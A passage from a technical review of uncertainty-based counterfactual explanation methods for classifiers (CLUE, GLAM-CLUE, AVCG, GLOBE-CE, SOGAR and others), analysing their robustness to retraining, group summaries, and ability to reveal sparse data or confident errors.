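They measured realism with IM1, which is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the target class divided by the error of one trained only on the original class. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the target class than the original. On breast-cancer data, their method scored 0.89, compared with 2.81 for the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise and 1.06 for JSMA, but it changed the inputs about twice as much as either. On MNIST it scored 0.98, compared with 1.12 and 1.11 for the other two, so its digits resembled the target class only slightly more than the original. Realism improved as the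 ensemble grew to about ten networks and then levelled off.

The approach works only if low uncertainty indicates a realistic input, and the noisy images that Antorán and colleagues got from a single gradient step show that it may not. Schut and colleagues recommend training the classifiers on adversarial examples as well, which made their counterfactuals more realistic but less sparse.

*QUCE* (Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues, 2024) uses "uncertainty" to mean how unlike the training data a counterfactual is, as measured by the loss of a VAE. Its search raises the probability of the target class while penalising this loss and the distance from the original. The VAE penalty can keep counterfactuals realistic, but it doesn't measure whether plausible models disagree about them. A third search, from Batten, Leofante and colleagues (2025), uses a Bayesian neural network.

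### Building counterfactuals from uncertainty alone

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier take the idea further in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could replace most of the many measures researchers have invented for the properties of a good counterfactual. As in Schut and colleagues' method, low epistemic uncertainty makes a counterfactual plausible and low aleatoric uncertainty makes it unambiguous. To be robust to new data and model changes, a counterfactual should have low total uncertainty throughout a small ball around it. Only closeness to the original and the number of changed features need a separate distance measure.

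The resulting search raises the target class's probability and lowers epistemic uncertainty nearby until that probability reaches 0.5. After that, it lowers aleatoric uncertainty too. Sokol and his co-authors tested the search on nine tabular datasets with ensembles of 20 networks. The version based only on uncertainty reached the target class reliably, but its counterfactuals were far from the originals and did poorly on plausibility. Adding a distance penalty largely fixed these problems but reduced validity somewhat.

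None of their six measures tests whether a counterfactual survives retraining, so the proposed definition of robustness still lacks a direct test. They also point out that uncertainty depends on the type of model. A linear classifier can be confident far from any training data, where a more flexible one would be unsure. A counterfactual with low uncertainty under one type of model may therefore fail under another.

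### A guarantee for small updates

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) proves a limit on how far a counterfactual's probability can fall when the model changes. Its search method, PSCE, looks for counterfactuals whose target-class probability is high on average across the plausible models (at least 1 − δ) and varies little between them. It also uses a VAE to keep the counterfactual realistic and close to the original.

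Suppose new data change the distribution over the model's weights from p₁ to p₂. The new average probability of the target class is then at least

$$1-\delta-2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)}$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are the same. With δ = 0.05, the counterfactual is certain to keep a probability of at least 0.5 if the divergence is no more than about 0.10. Above about 0.45, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The bound can be tightened because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so the proof works without the factor of 2. This would raise the limit in the example from about 0.10 to about 0.41.

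Duell and Fan tested the formula on breast-cancer data. They trained a Bayesian neural network on 95% of the data, then updated it five times, each time with another 1%. The updates changed only the last layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The divergence stayed below 0.0005, the guaranteed probability was around 0.97, and the actual probability never fell below 0.997.

These updates hardly changed the network, and Duell and Fan say the bound is only useful when the learning rate is small. Their second theorem, which bounds how much the variance between models can grow, is even more restrictive. Once the divergence exceeds about 0.0035, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound is above 0.25, the highest variance a probability can have. A bank that retrains its network from new random weights could easily change it too much for either bound to be useful.

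### The AVCG objective

AVCG trains an encoder and a generator together. The encoder takes the input x and the target class y′ and outputs a distribution q over codes z. The generator g takes x, y′ and one of these codes, and outputs the counterfactual x′ = g(x, y′, z). The aim is a high probability of the target class when both the model and the code are random:

$$\log\iint P_\theta\bigl(y'\mid g(x,y',z)\bigr)\,p(z)\,P(\theta)\,dz\,d\theta$$

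Here θ stands for the weights of one plausible model, P(θ) is the distribution over such models, and p(z) is a standard bell curve over codes.

Duell and colleagues replace this expression with a lower bound. They draw the codes from the encoder, correct for this with a KL term, and move the logarithm inside the average. The average of some logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average, so raising the bound pushes up the quantity they care about. Reversing the sign and adding a distance penalty gives the loss for one input:

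$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\bigl[\log P_\theta(y'\mid x')\bigr]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x,y')\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\bigl[d(x',x)\bigr]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy that Schut and colleagues minimise, averaged over codes as well as models. AVCG minimises it once, over a whole training set, instead of separately for each input.

Moving the logarithm inside the average penalises counterfactuals on which the models disagree. If two models each give the target class a probability of 0.5, the first term is 0.69. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, their average is still 0.5, but the term rises to 2.31, almost entirely because of the 0.01.

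The KL term keeps the codes close to the bell curve, so that different random codes can give different counterfactuals for the same input. Unlike an ordinary VAE, AVCG has no term that rewards accurate reconstruction, so only the distance penalty makes the counterfactual resemble the original. The weight λ is therefore important, but Duell and colleagues do not give the value they used.

If all the plausible models confidently agree on a class, predictive entropy is low as well, so AVCG might also produce uncertainty counterfactuals. Duell and colleagues did not test this.

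### Two ways to choose the plausible models

AVCG-B, the Bayesian version, represents the plausible models by applying Monte Carlo dropout to one trained classifier. It draws new dropout patterns at each training step, so the generator keeps training against new variants of that classifier.

AVCG-R uses a Rashomon set, which is a set of models that perform almost equally well but may disagree on individual inputs. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(θ) is a model's loss on validation data and L* is the best loss, the set is

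$$\Theta_R=\{\theta : L(\theta)\le L^{*}+\varepsilon\}$$

Duell and colleagues create candidate models by fixing dropout patterns, then keep those that meet this condition. The generator trains equally on all the models they keep. The filter excludes poor models, which AVCG-B may include.

The reported results are for ε = 0 and ε = 0.8. A value of 0.8 may be too high to exclude many models. If the loss is cross-entropy, a two-class model that gives every input even odds has a loss of 0.69, so a set with ε = 0.8 could include models that do no better than guessing. The set may then contain nearly every dropout pattern, which would make AVCG-R similar to AVCG-B.

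### Do the counterfactuals survive retraining?

The main experiments used four tabular datasets: census records labelled by income, breast cancer, heart disease and spam email (Spambase). Duell and colleagues ran each experiment with 5 random seeds and 100 inputs per dataset. To test robustness, they trained five new networks on the same data and measured how often those networks assigned the counterfactuals to the intended class. The appendix adds two image datasets.

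| Dataset | AVCG-R, ε = 0 | AVCG-R, ε = 0.8 | AVCG-B | Schut and colleagues | Batten and colleagues | QUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 74.9% | 88.3% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 59.1% | 93.4% |
| Spambase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 53.0% |
| MNIST | 48.2% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 25.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
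| CIFAR-10 | 32.4% | 51.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 6.8% | 25.4% |

AVCG did at least as well as every search on all six datasets, except that one version was 0.1 percentage points lower on heart disease. On Spambase, nearly all of its counterfactuals worked on the new networks, compared with 77.3% for Schut and colleagues' search and 75.5% for Batten and colleagues'. QUCE scored low on Spambase because only about 55% of its counterfactuals worked even on the original classifier. Nearly as many worked on the new networks.

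The image results give the best evidence that training against many models helps. With ε = 0, the Rashomon set for each image dataset seems to have contained only one model. Duell and colleagues report the share of models in the set that accepted each counterfactual, and for the three searches the standard deviation of that share is what one would expect if every value were 0 or 1. AVCG-R with ε = 0 was therefore probably trained against a single model, and 48.2% of its MNIST counterfactuals worked on new networks. That figure rose to 82.3% with the larger set and 89.1% with AVCG-B's changing dropout patterns. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern.

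On tabular data, all three versions scored close to 100%, so the table can't show how much the choice of models mattered. A generator trained against one ordinary network would be a useful control, but Duell and colleagues don't include one in their tables. They conclude from the tabular data that AVCG-R is stable across values of ε, but the image results contradict this.

The tables also omit the distance between each counterfactual and its original. A larger change usually moves an input further into the target class, where retraining is less likely to change its predicted class. With a higher probability threshold, the counterfactuals from Schut and colleagues' search would probably survive retraining more often, but they would be further from the originals. A fair test would compare the methods at the same average distance. It should also include PSCE, which was designed for robustness.

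The rivals' scores also depend on the set-up. Duell and Fan found that Batten and colleagues' method reached the intended class for 48% of MNIST digits with a dropout classifier, compared with 80% to 83% in the AVCG experiments. The standard deviations in the AVCG tables are labelled as the spread over five seeds, but the values for validity match the spread over individual counterfactuals. The tables therefore don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

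### Where the 99% figure comes from

Duell and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to estimate the chance that a counterfactual survives retraining. The inequality limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. Let f be the probability that a randomly chosen model gives the target class, with average f̄ and variance σ² across the Rashomon set. For any margin β,

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(f>\bar f-\beta\bigr)\ge 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

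In their example for the Adult income data, the measured variance is about 0.002, and they assume an average of 0.95. With two classes, the counterfactual remains valid if f stays above 0.5, so the margin is 0.45:

$$1-\frac{0.002}{0.45^2}=1-\frac{0.002}{0.2025}\approx 0.990$$

At least 99% of the models should therefore accept the counterfactual. This bound depends heavily on the low variance. The average alone implies only that at least 90% of the models accept it, because the average could not reach 0.95 if more than a tenth gave 0.5 or less. If the variance were 0.02, Chebyshev's inequality would also give only about 90%.

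The calculation assumes that the retrained model is a random draw from the same Rashomon set. Duell and colleagues justify this by saying that networks trained from different random starting weights reach similar losses. But they built their set by applying dropout patterns to one trained network, and a network trained from new starting weights can differ from every model in that set.

The image results show that the assumption can fail. Every version of AVCG produced counterfactuals that all the models in its Rashomon set accepted. If retrained networks were draws from that set, they should have accepted nearly all of these counterfactuals too, but on CIFAR-10 they accepted between 32% and 77%. The near-perfect scores on tabular data are consistent with the assumption, but the 99% figure would not apply if the bank in the earlier example had also collected different data or switched to another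 type of model.

### Does everyone get the same answer?

A generator that gave everyone the same typical member of the target class would score very well on most of these tests. If the original classifier and the new networks all put that example in the target class with high confidence, the generator's validity would be 100% before and after retraining. Some results on Adult income suggest AVCG may do something close to this.

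Changing the random code has almost no effect on AVCG's counterfactuals for the Adult income dataset. The diversity score, which measures how much the counterfactuals for one person vary when the code changes, was between 0.017 and 0.030 on Adult income, compared with more than 0.65 on the other tabular datasets.

Duell and colleagues also added noise to each input and measured how far the counterfactual moved, relative to its distance from the original. On the Adult income dataset, the result was 0 to four decimal places. They count this as robustness, and similar people probably should get similar advice, but a generator that ignores its input would also score 0.

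These two measures concern one person at a time. The most informative measure for comparing people is implausibility, the average distance from a counterfactual to all the training examples of its target class. This distance should vary if counterfactuals keep much of what distinguishes one person from another. The table compares the standard deviation of implausibility for AVCG-B with that for QUCE, which had the lowest of the three searches.

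| Dataset | AVCG-B | QUCE |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.047 | 2.055 |
| Spambase | 0.091 | 2.860 |
| Heart disease | 0.123 | 0.375 |
| Breast cancer | 0.594 | 1.117 |

On Adult income, implausibility varied about 44 times less for AVCG-B than for QUCE, most likely because the generator returns nearly the same record for everyone with the same target class. The pattern was similar on Spambase, but diversity was 0.776, so the generator may have a small cluster of answers, and which one it returns may depend more on the random code than on the email.

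This is an interpretation, and the paper does not settle it. Different records can be equally far, on average, from the members of a class, so similar implausibility scores don't prove the records are the same. IM1 varied more on Adult income, with a mean of 0.769 and a standard deviation of 0.214. That could reflect real differences between the counterfactuals, or only differences between target classes and training runs. The appendix reports the effect of removing individual loss terms, but only on heart disease and Spambase, and it doesn't compare the counterfactuals that different people receive.

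If the interpretation is right, a 22-year-old cashier and a 60-year-old farmer would both be given the same high earner's profile as their counterfactual. The advice would remain valid after retraining but be of little use to either of them, especially since nothing in AVCG's loss keeps age or sex fixed. One could test the interpretation by replacing each counterfactual with the generator's average output for that target class and repeating the tests. If the scores barely changed, the generator would be making little use of its input. The obvious remedy would then be a larger λ, and the tests on retrained networks would show how much robustness would be lost.

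## Can one mapper describe a whole group of uncertain inputs?

If a classifier is uncertain about 500 handwritten 4s, CLUE returns 500 counterfactuals, and someone has to look through them to find out what the digits have in common. A GLAM-CLUE mapper returns a single shift for the whole group, and for MNIST that shift is 20 numbers. Ley and colleagues present the mapper partly as a summary of CLUE that practitioners can use to audit how a model behaves on uncertain inputs.

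### Translating a shift into features

The decoder can turn the same 20 numbers into different pixel changes for different digits. For a small shift θ, the change in the image is approximately

$$\mu(z+\theta)-\mu(z)\approx J(z)\,\theta$$

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives showing how each pixel responds to each number in the code z. With a linear decoder, J would be the same everywhere and every digit would change in the same way. A neural-network decoder isn't linear, so J differs from digit to digit.

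Suppose one number in the code controls how far a 4 leans and another controls how wide its top is. A shift that opens the top would remove ink from the top centre of an upright 4, but from pixels further to the right on a 4 that leans right. A person would describe both changes as "open the top", but the average of the pixel changes would show only two faint smudges.

One way to translate the shift is to decode the group's average code with and without it. This is quick, but the average may not resemble any real member, so decoding a dozen members with and without the shift is safer. For tabular data, one could list the average change in each feature and its spread, because an average near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions.

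There is some evidence that one latent direction can work across many images. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) studied class-changing counterfactuals with a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that stores most of an image's content in a code, usually of 512 numbers. They made many small changes to one image's code, decoded the results, and recorded the classifier's score and how different each image looked from the original. They then trained a small network to predict both quantities from the code and used its gradient as a direction. Moving other images' codes in this direction could change the classifier's decision across a dataset, although they chose how far to move each image separately.

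Sobieski and Biecek also trace each image's path along the direction to find which visible changes affected the classifier. The same analysis could show which pixel changes in a GLAM-CLUE shift lower the entropy and which are incidental.

### When the best shift is zero

A single shift fails when members of the group need opposite changes. Suppose the 4s that the classifier is certain about are upright, with codes at 0. Half of the uncertain 4s lean too far left, with codes at −3, and half lean too far right, with codes at +3. After a shift of θ, the average squared distance to the nearest certain point is

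$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(-3+\theta)^2+(3+\theta)^2\bigr]=\theta^2+9$$

This is lowest when θ is 0. The difference between the group means, where training starts, is also 0, and the penalty on long shifts favours 0 as well. The mapper therefore returns a plain reconstruction of each digit and explains nothing. Dividing the digits into two clusters solves the problem, because shifts of +3 and −3 move every code exactly to 0. (With a penalty weight of 0.4, the shifts would stop at +2.8 and −2.8.)

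The result can be more misleading if one kind of digit is more common than the other. Suppose 80% of the uncertain codes are at −3 and 20% are at +3, and the classifier is certain about any code within 1 of zero.

| Shift | Where −3 lands | Where +3 lands | Average squared distance | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 3 | 9 | 0% |
| 1.8 | −1.2 | 4.8 | 5.76 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 7.2 | 80% |
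| +3 and −3, one per cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Without a penalty, training produces a shift of 1.8, which makes none of the inputs certain and moves a fifth of them further from the certain points. A shift of 3 would make 80% of them certain, but it has a higher loss because squaring gives heavy weight to the few codes that land at 6. A mapper can therefore lower its training loss substantially without finding a change that makes any input certain.

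Ley and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a two-dimensional drawing in which no single shift moves the uncertain points onto the certain ones. They suggest splitting the uncertain points, for instance into three clusters, or training a more complex mapper.

A related problem appeared in preliminary trials on a black-and-white version of Synbols, a dataset of computer-generated characters. Some characters were light on a dark background and others dark on a light one, and the difference-between-means baselines gave "almost incoherent results". If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), closing a gap in a light character changes a pixel from 0 to 1, while closing the same gap in a dark character changes it from 1 to 0. When both backgrounds are equally common, these changes of +1 and −1 average to zero.

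Ley and colleagues suspect that light and dark versions of a character have codes in different regions of latent space, and that the average code therefore represents neither. They don't report results for a trained mapper on Synbols. Such a mapper would have a poor starting point, but training might still find a shift that suits one of the backgrounds.

### Clustering first

Training a shift takes seconds, so Ley and colleagues expect clustering to preserve most of GLAM-CLUE's speed. Choosing the clusters is difficult, though. Grouping similar codes would probably separate the light and dark Synbols backgrounds, the split those images require. But it could also divide uncertain 4s by stroke thickness when the important difference is whether the top should open or close.

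In *GLANCE*, Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) address this problem for counterfactuals that change a decision. They argue that clusters based only on features can contain people who need very different changes, so any shared change will either be too hard to make or fail for many of them. Their method clusters people by the changes they need as well as by their features.

1. Divide the people with unfavourable decisions into many small clusters.
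2. Find several different changes that would reverse the decision for the centre of each cluster.
3. Merge the two clusters with the smallest total distance, adding the distance between their centres to the distance between their average changes.
4. Repeat step 3 until the chosen number of clusters remains, then select one change for each.

For uncertainty, one could run CLUE from the centre of each small cluster and use the resulting shifts in steps 2 and 3. In the example above, the centres at −3 and +3 would need opposite shifts of +3 and −3, so the method would probably keep the two clusters separate.

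Every extra cluster makes the summary longer and leaves fewer examples for learning each shift. Three clusters for each of the ten digits would give 30 shifts that keep the class the same, and three for every pair of classes would give 300. A reader also needs to know which inputs belong to each cluster, but latent clusters have no ready-made description such as "applicants under 25". If every input had its own cluster, the summary would be a list of separate explanations.

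### Using a more flexible mapper

A neural network could learn to map both −3 and +3 to 0 without clustering. But the change would then depend on the input, so a reader would have to study the network's outputs much as they would study CLUE counterfactuals.

There are intermediate options. The mapper could shrink every code towards a central point c:

$$G(z)=c+a(z-c)$$

With c = 0 and a = 1/3, the codes at −3 and +3 move to −1 and +1, and the classifier becomes certain about both. A reader can still summarise this mapper as showing that the digits need to become more typical. For a 20-number code, it has only 21 parameters, compared with 420 for a general linear mapper with a shift. However, it can't add the same missing stroke to every digit unless c lies in the direction that adds that stroke, and with a = 0 it would turn every digit into the same one.

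Another possibility is to generate the individual counterfactuals with a neural network and then cluster the changes it makes. The clusters would summarise the group, and errors in that summary would not affect the individual explanations.

### How other methods summarise a group

Most research on group summaries concerns class-changing counterfactuals, usually for people who received an unfavourable decision. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which produces two levels of if-then rules. The outer rule defines a subgroup, such as foreign workers, and the inner rules specify which feature values its members should change. AReS chooses a small set of rules that apply to many people, usually reverse the decision, and require small changes.

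Following the rules produced the desired prediction from a neural network classifier for 78% of people on credit data, 97% on bail data and 99% on COMPAS. With a random forest on the credit data, it did so for only 40%. Rawal and Lakkaraju built and evaluated the rules on the same half of each dataset, so the rules might work less well for new people. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules, which they consider few enough for a person to understand.

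GLOBE-CE, the later method from Ley and colleagues, gives a group one direction δ but lets each input j move a different distance along it:

$$x'_j=x_j+k_j\,\delta$$

Suppose five loan applicants need to earn £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £20,000 more to be accepted. If they must all have the same increase, it has to be £20,000 to work for all five, although £4,000 is enough for four of them. If each applicant can have a different increase, all five can be accepted with an average increase of £6,000, and "earn more" still describes the change for the whole group.

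GLOBE-CE finds the direction by sampling random changes of a fixed size and keeping the one that alters the most predictions. It then tries up to 1,000 lengths and records the shortest that changes each input's prediction. The table shows results for neural networks. Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction changed. A cost of 1 means switching one category or moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range.

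| Dataset | AReS | Faster AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51% at 2.31 | 64% at 1.45 | 66% at 1.53 | 70% at 1.46 |
| German credit | 73% at 1.6 | 72% at 1.43 | 85% at 1.2 | 90% at 1.1 |
| Credit-card default | 7% at 1.0 | 99.8% at 4.2 | 98.5% at 1.3 | 100% at 1.1 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5% at 1.0 | 52% at 5.5 | 93% at 4.3 | 95% at 3.8 |

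GLOBE-CE took between 2 and 10 seconds in these tests, while the original AReS took from 101 seconds to nearly three hours. AReS appears to have the lowest cost on the last two datasets, but its average includes only the 5% to 7% of people for whom it worked, and they may have been the easiest to help.

Extra directions helped more in some other tests. With boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, using three directions instead of one raised coverage from 58% to 80% on HELOC and from 78% to 91% on COMPAS. But coverage fell from 95% to 83% on German credit, perhaps because the directions came from random samples.

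GLOBE-CE would need two directions for the codes at −3 and +3, because it uses only positive lengths. If it allowed negative lengths, a single direction could fit both clusters, but the summary would no longer show which way to change the slant.

Kavouras and colleagues object that GLOBE-CE's summary is less simple than it looks, because there can be as many separate changes as people if everyone moves a different distance. The GLOBE-CE paper argues that people can easily interpret a range of lengths but not a range of directions. This seems reasonable for income, where the length is an amount of money. The length of a latent shift has no such unit, so a reader would need to see decoded examples at several lengths.

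Varying the length also takes more computation. With 300 sets of classifier weights, trying ten lengths takes 3,000 forward passes per input, which is still less than a full CLUE search, but trying 1,000 lengths takes 300,000, which is far more.

### Comparisons from 2026

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares several group methods using the same data splits and classifiers. GLOBE-CE and a one-group version of GLANCE changed nearly every prediction, while AReS had a success rate of only 17% on the Adult income data. The paper attributes the difference to GLOBE-CE and GLANCE varying the size of the change. This explains GLOBE-CE's result better than GLANCE's, because GLANCE, as Kavouras and colleagues describe it, selects one fixed change for each cluster.

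The benchmark also showed that a change suited to the centre of a group tends to push members near its edge into regions with little data. This could be a particular problem when the goal is to reduce uncertainty, because a classifier should be less certain in such regions. The change could make the classifier certain about typical members but less certain than before about unusual ones.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) presents SOGAR, which uses a small decision tree to sort people into groups and gives everyone in a group the same change. It returns every tree of the permitted size that no other such tree beats on both cost and number of failures. The table gives results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree classifier. Cost is the largest change in any one feature, measured by the share of the population it moves a person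 past, and the percentage is the share of people for whom the change failed. CET is an earlier method that also uses a tree.

| Method | German credit | Bank marketing | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.19, 65% fail | 0.36, 80% fail | Over an hour |
| CET | 0.13, 31% fail | 0.60, 1% fail | Over an hour |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.91, 23% fail | 0.92, under 1% fail | 0.97, 0% fail |
| GLANCE | 0.52, under 1% fail | 0.71, under 1% fail | 0.93, under 1% fail |
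| SOGAR | 0.11, 3% fail | 0.19, 6% fail | 0.35, 17% fail |

GLOBE-CE and GLANCE usually succeeded, but they required very large changes. A cost of 0.97 means moving a feature's value past those of almost the entire population. T-CREx, which also assigns changes with a tree, failed for more than half the people in every LightGBM test.

This comparison favours SOGAR in several ways. SOGAR minimises the same cost that the test measures, whereas GLOBE-CE was designed around a different one. The reported SOGAR result comes from the tree with the lowest sum of cost and failure rate among thousands. A tree of this depth can also have up to eight subgroups, so its summary can take longer to read than a single direction. The results still show that a method can have a high success rate but a very high cost.

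Chatzis and colleagues also used SOGAR to compare men and women in the Adult data. The sum of cost and failure rate was higher for women in 96.4% of 4,142 trees, by 0.093 on average. The gap was smallest among the trees with the fewest failures or the lowest costs. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE produce summaries with few failures and high costs, so an auditor who used only one of them could underestimate the gap.

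### What a group summary should report

For uncertainty, the most important figure is the share of members that the shift makes certain. If τ is the highest entropy that counts as certain, then for N members this share is

$$S(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[H\bigl(y\mid\mu(z_n+\theta)\bigr)\le\tau\bigr]$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. Computing S takes one uncertainty estimate per member. For 500 members and 300 sets of weights, that is 150,000 forward passes, about as many as 14 full CLUE searches, and it only has to be done once for each shift. The summary should also give S(0), the share that becomes certain through encoding and decoding alone. In the 80/20 example, S is 0% for the trained shift of 1.8 and 80% for a shift of 3, so S would reveal the problem that the training loss hides.

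The summary should also give the average distance between the counterfactuals and the originals, with a note on whether that average includes the failures. Kavouras and colleagues define average cost only over people whose decision changes, as the GLOBE-CE comparison does. On that definition, the average can look better because the shift fails for everyone who needs a large change. Two shifts are therefore easiest to compare when they make the same share of members certain. Plotting S against the average distance as the shift grows from zero to its full length would show the trade-off for the whole group.

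Both figures should be measured on inputs the mapper was not trained on. Chatzis and colleagues did this for SOGAR on employee data and found costs and failure rates close to those in training.

Third, the summary should report which members the shift fails, because the failures may share a cause that a count wouldn't reveal. In the 80/20 case, decoded examples would show that every failure leans right, and the user could then train a second mapper for those digits. For tabular data, the summary could give the failure rate by age, sex or any other feature of interest. It should also include the number of members that the shift made more uncertain.

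User studies suggest that such details affect what people conclude. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features. Of the participants who saw AReS's rules, 70% described the bias correctly, while none of the ten who saw averages of individual explanations did. Rawal and Lakkaraju also recommend showing each rule's accuracy alongside it.

The GLOBE-CE study analysed answers from 16 of its 24 participants. In one of its models, most rejected women needed a change with a cost of 1 and most rejected men needed one with a cost of 2, even though the model was biased against women. Seven of the eight people who saw GLOBE-CE's summary described this correctly, but none of the eight who saw AReS's rules did. Only GLOBE-CE's summary showed how many people each rule applied to. The groups were small, but someone reading a GLAM-CLUE shift would face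 the same difficulty if the summary didn't say how many digits the shift works for.

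## Can a mapper reveal sparse data or unreliable uncertainty?

Antorán and colleagues suggest that the features behind a model's uncertainty can show "in which regions the training data is sparse", and so reveal under-represented groups. Ley and colleagues begin with the same claim, but add that summarising uncertainty over many inputs matters for finding sparse data, and offer GLAM-CLUE as a way to produce such summaries.

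The claim motivates both papers, but neither appears to test it. The GLAM-CLUE experiments measure uncertainty, distance, predicted class and computing time. Antorán and colleagues came closer in a small study where they removed crossed 7s from the training digits, but they did not ask participants which shape was missing.

### Sparse data or overlapping classes?

GLAM-CLUE sorts inputs by total predictive entropy, which is high where data are sparse but also where classes overlap in dense data. Suppose a bank has thousands of records of self-employed borrowers, about half of whom repaid. The model will be uncertain about new self-employed applicants, and a mapper might make it certain by changing "self-employed" to "salaried". A data scientist who took this as a sign of sparse data would collect more records of the same kind, which would not help. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled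 Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that an extra feature can help in such cases. For the bank, the number of years in business might separate the borrowers who repay from those who don't.

A search for sparse data should therefore sort the inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone. This is an easy change, because GLAM-CLUE uses the uncertainty estimate only to form the groups. But the usual entropy formula can hide some sparse regions. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to a total with a fixed maximum, which is 1 bit for two classes. If the members of an ensemble have an average entropy of 0.9 bits for some applicant, the epistemic part can't exceed 0.1 bits, however few similar applicants the bank has seen. A rare group with unpredictable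 outcomes could therefore get a lower epistemic score than a better-represented group with predictable ones.

A more basic problem is that GLAM-CLUE learns its shift from uncertain inputs in the training data. If those data include nobody under 25, neither does the uncertain group, so the shift can't reflect applicants of that age. If they include a few, the model has already trained on them and is probably less uncertain about them than about new applicants of the same age. CLUE avoids this problem because it starts its search from the new input. A mapper could avoid it too if the user trained it on uncertain inputs received after deployment. Sorting these inputs by uncertainty requires no labels, and the model's predictions could replace the true classes.

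Even a mapper trained on the right inputs may not single out the sparse feature. Younger borrowers tend to have lower incomes and shorter credit histories, so a realistic shift towards older borrowers would change all three features, and age might not change the most. The data scientist would have to check how many training records cover each changed feature. The mapper would still save some work if it reduced the list from 23 features to three.

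### When the VAE erases the rare feature

A mapper can change only the features that the latent code represents. The VAE normally learns from the same data as the classifier, so the code may leave out features that are rare in those data. VAE training rewards accuracy averaged over all images. If one image in 200 has a crossed 7, learning to draw the crossbar reduces the average error by only 1/200 of the reduction on each of those images.

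In the worst case, the encoder gives a crossed 7 the same code as a plain 7, and the decoder draws a plain 7, which the classifier is certain about. The digit then needs no shift, so training on it does not push θ away from zero, and someone who looked only at the shift would learn nothing about crossbars.

The crossbar would still show up in the difference between the original image and the counterfactual. But it would show up equally well in the difference between the original and its plain reconstruction, so the VAE would be revealing it, not the mapper.

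Antorán and colleagues suggest fixing this by training the VAE on unlabelled data as well. For example, a bank might have thousands of applications from young people it never lent to. It doesn't know whether they would have repaid, so the classifier can't learn from these applications, but the VAE can. The latent code could then represent young applicants properly, even though the classifier would still have few or no labelled examples of them.

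A bank with both datasets could also compare them directly, and a chart of ages would show the gap without a mapper. The mapper may still have an advantage because it should pick out only the gaps that make the classifier uncertain, while a direct comparison would also list the possibly many differences that don't affect the predictions.

### Confident errors

A mapper has a much better chance of revealing sparse data than of revealing that the uncertainty estimate is wrong. Sparse data tend to raise a good estimate, but the estimate itself determines which inputs count as uncertain. If a model is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 inputs and gets 60 of the other 900 wrong, those 60 errors don't count as uncertain, so the mapper is unlikely to reveal them.

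| Model's estimate | Prediction | Inputs | Role in training the mapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Right or wrong | 100 | Starting points |
| Certain | Right | 840 | Targets |
| Certain | Wrong | 60 | Targets |

The mapper explains none of the 60 errors, since users ask for explanations only when the model is uncertain. It may also move uncertain inputs towards those errors. The errors make up 6.7% of the targets, so if each uncertain input had a random target, about 7 of the 100 would move towards an error. The real number could be higher, because the loss uses the nearest target and errors probably lie near the borders between classes, as do many uncertain inputs.

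Dividing the inputs by class does not prevent this. If they are grouped by true label, a 4 that the classifier confidently misclassifies as a 9 counts as a certain 4, and the mapper may learn to make uncertain 4s look like 9s. If they are grouped by prediction, a 9 confidently misclassified as a 4 counts as a certain 4 instead. The simple solution is to drop every certain input whose prediction differs from its label, which leaves 840 targets in the example. This doesn't work for mappers trained on CLUE's counterfactuals, because those have no true labels. Checking them would require human labels or a synthetic test like that of Antorán and colleagues, where the true probabilities are known.

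Cleaning the targets still leaves the 60 errors unexplained. The most direct way to find them is to compare error rates between groups. If 150 of the 900 certain inputs come from applicants under 25 and 45 of the errors are among them, the error rate is 30% for that group and 2% for everyone else. An auditor with labelled data would see this difference, but a mapper trained on the 100 uncertain inputs might not change age at all. The comparison only works if someone has recorded age and thinks to check it.

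A mapper could expose some unreliable estimates indirectly. If it changes an ambiguous digit into one that the model is certain about but people still find ambiguous, the model's uncertainty estimate for the new digit is probably wrong. An auditor could ask several people to label a sample of the mapper's outputs, then look for images where they disagree but the model is confident. This would reveal problems only for the kinds of images the mapper produces.

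### Why disagreement misses some errors

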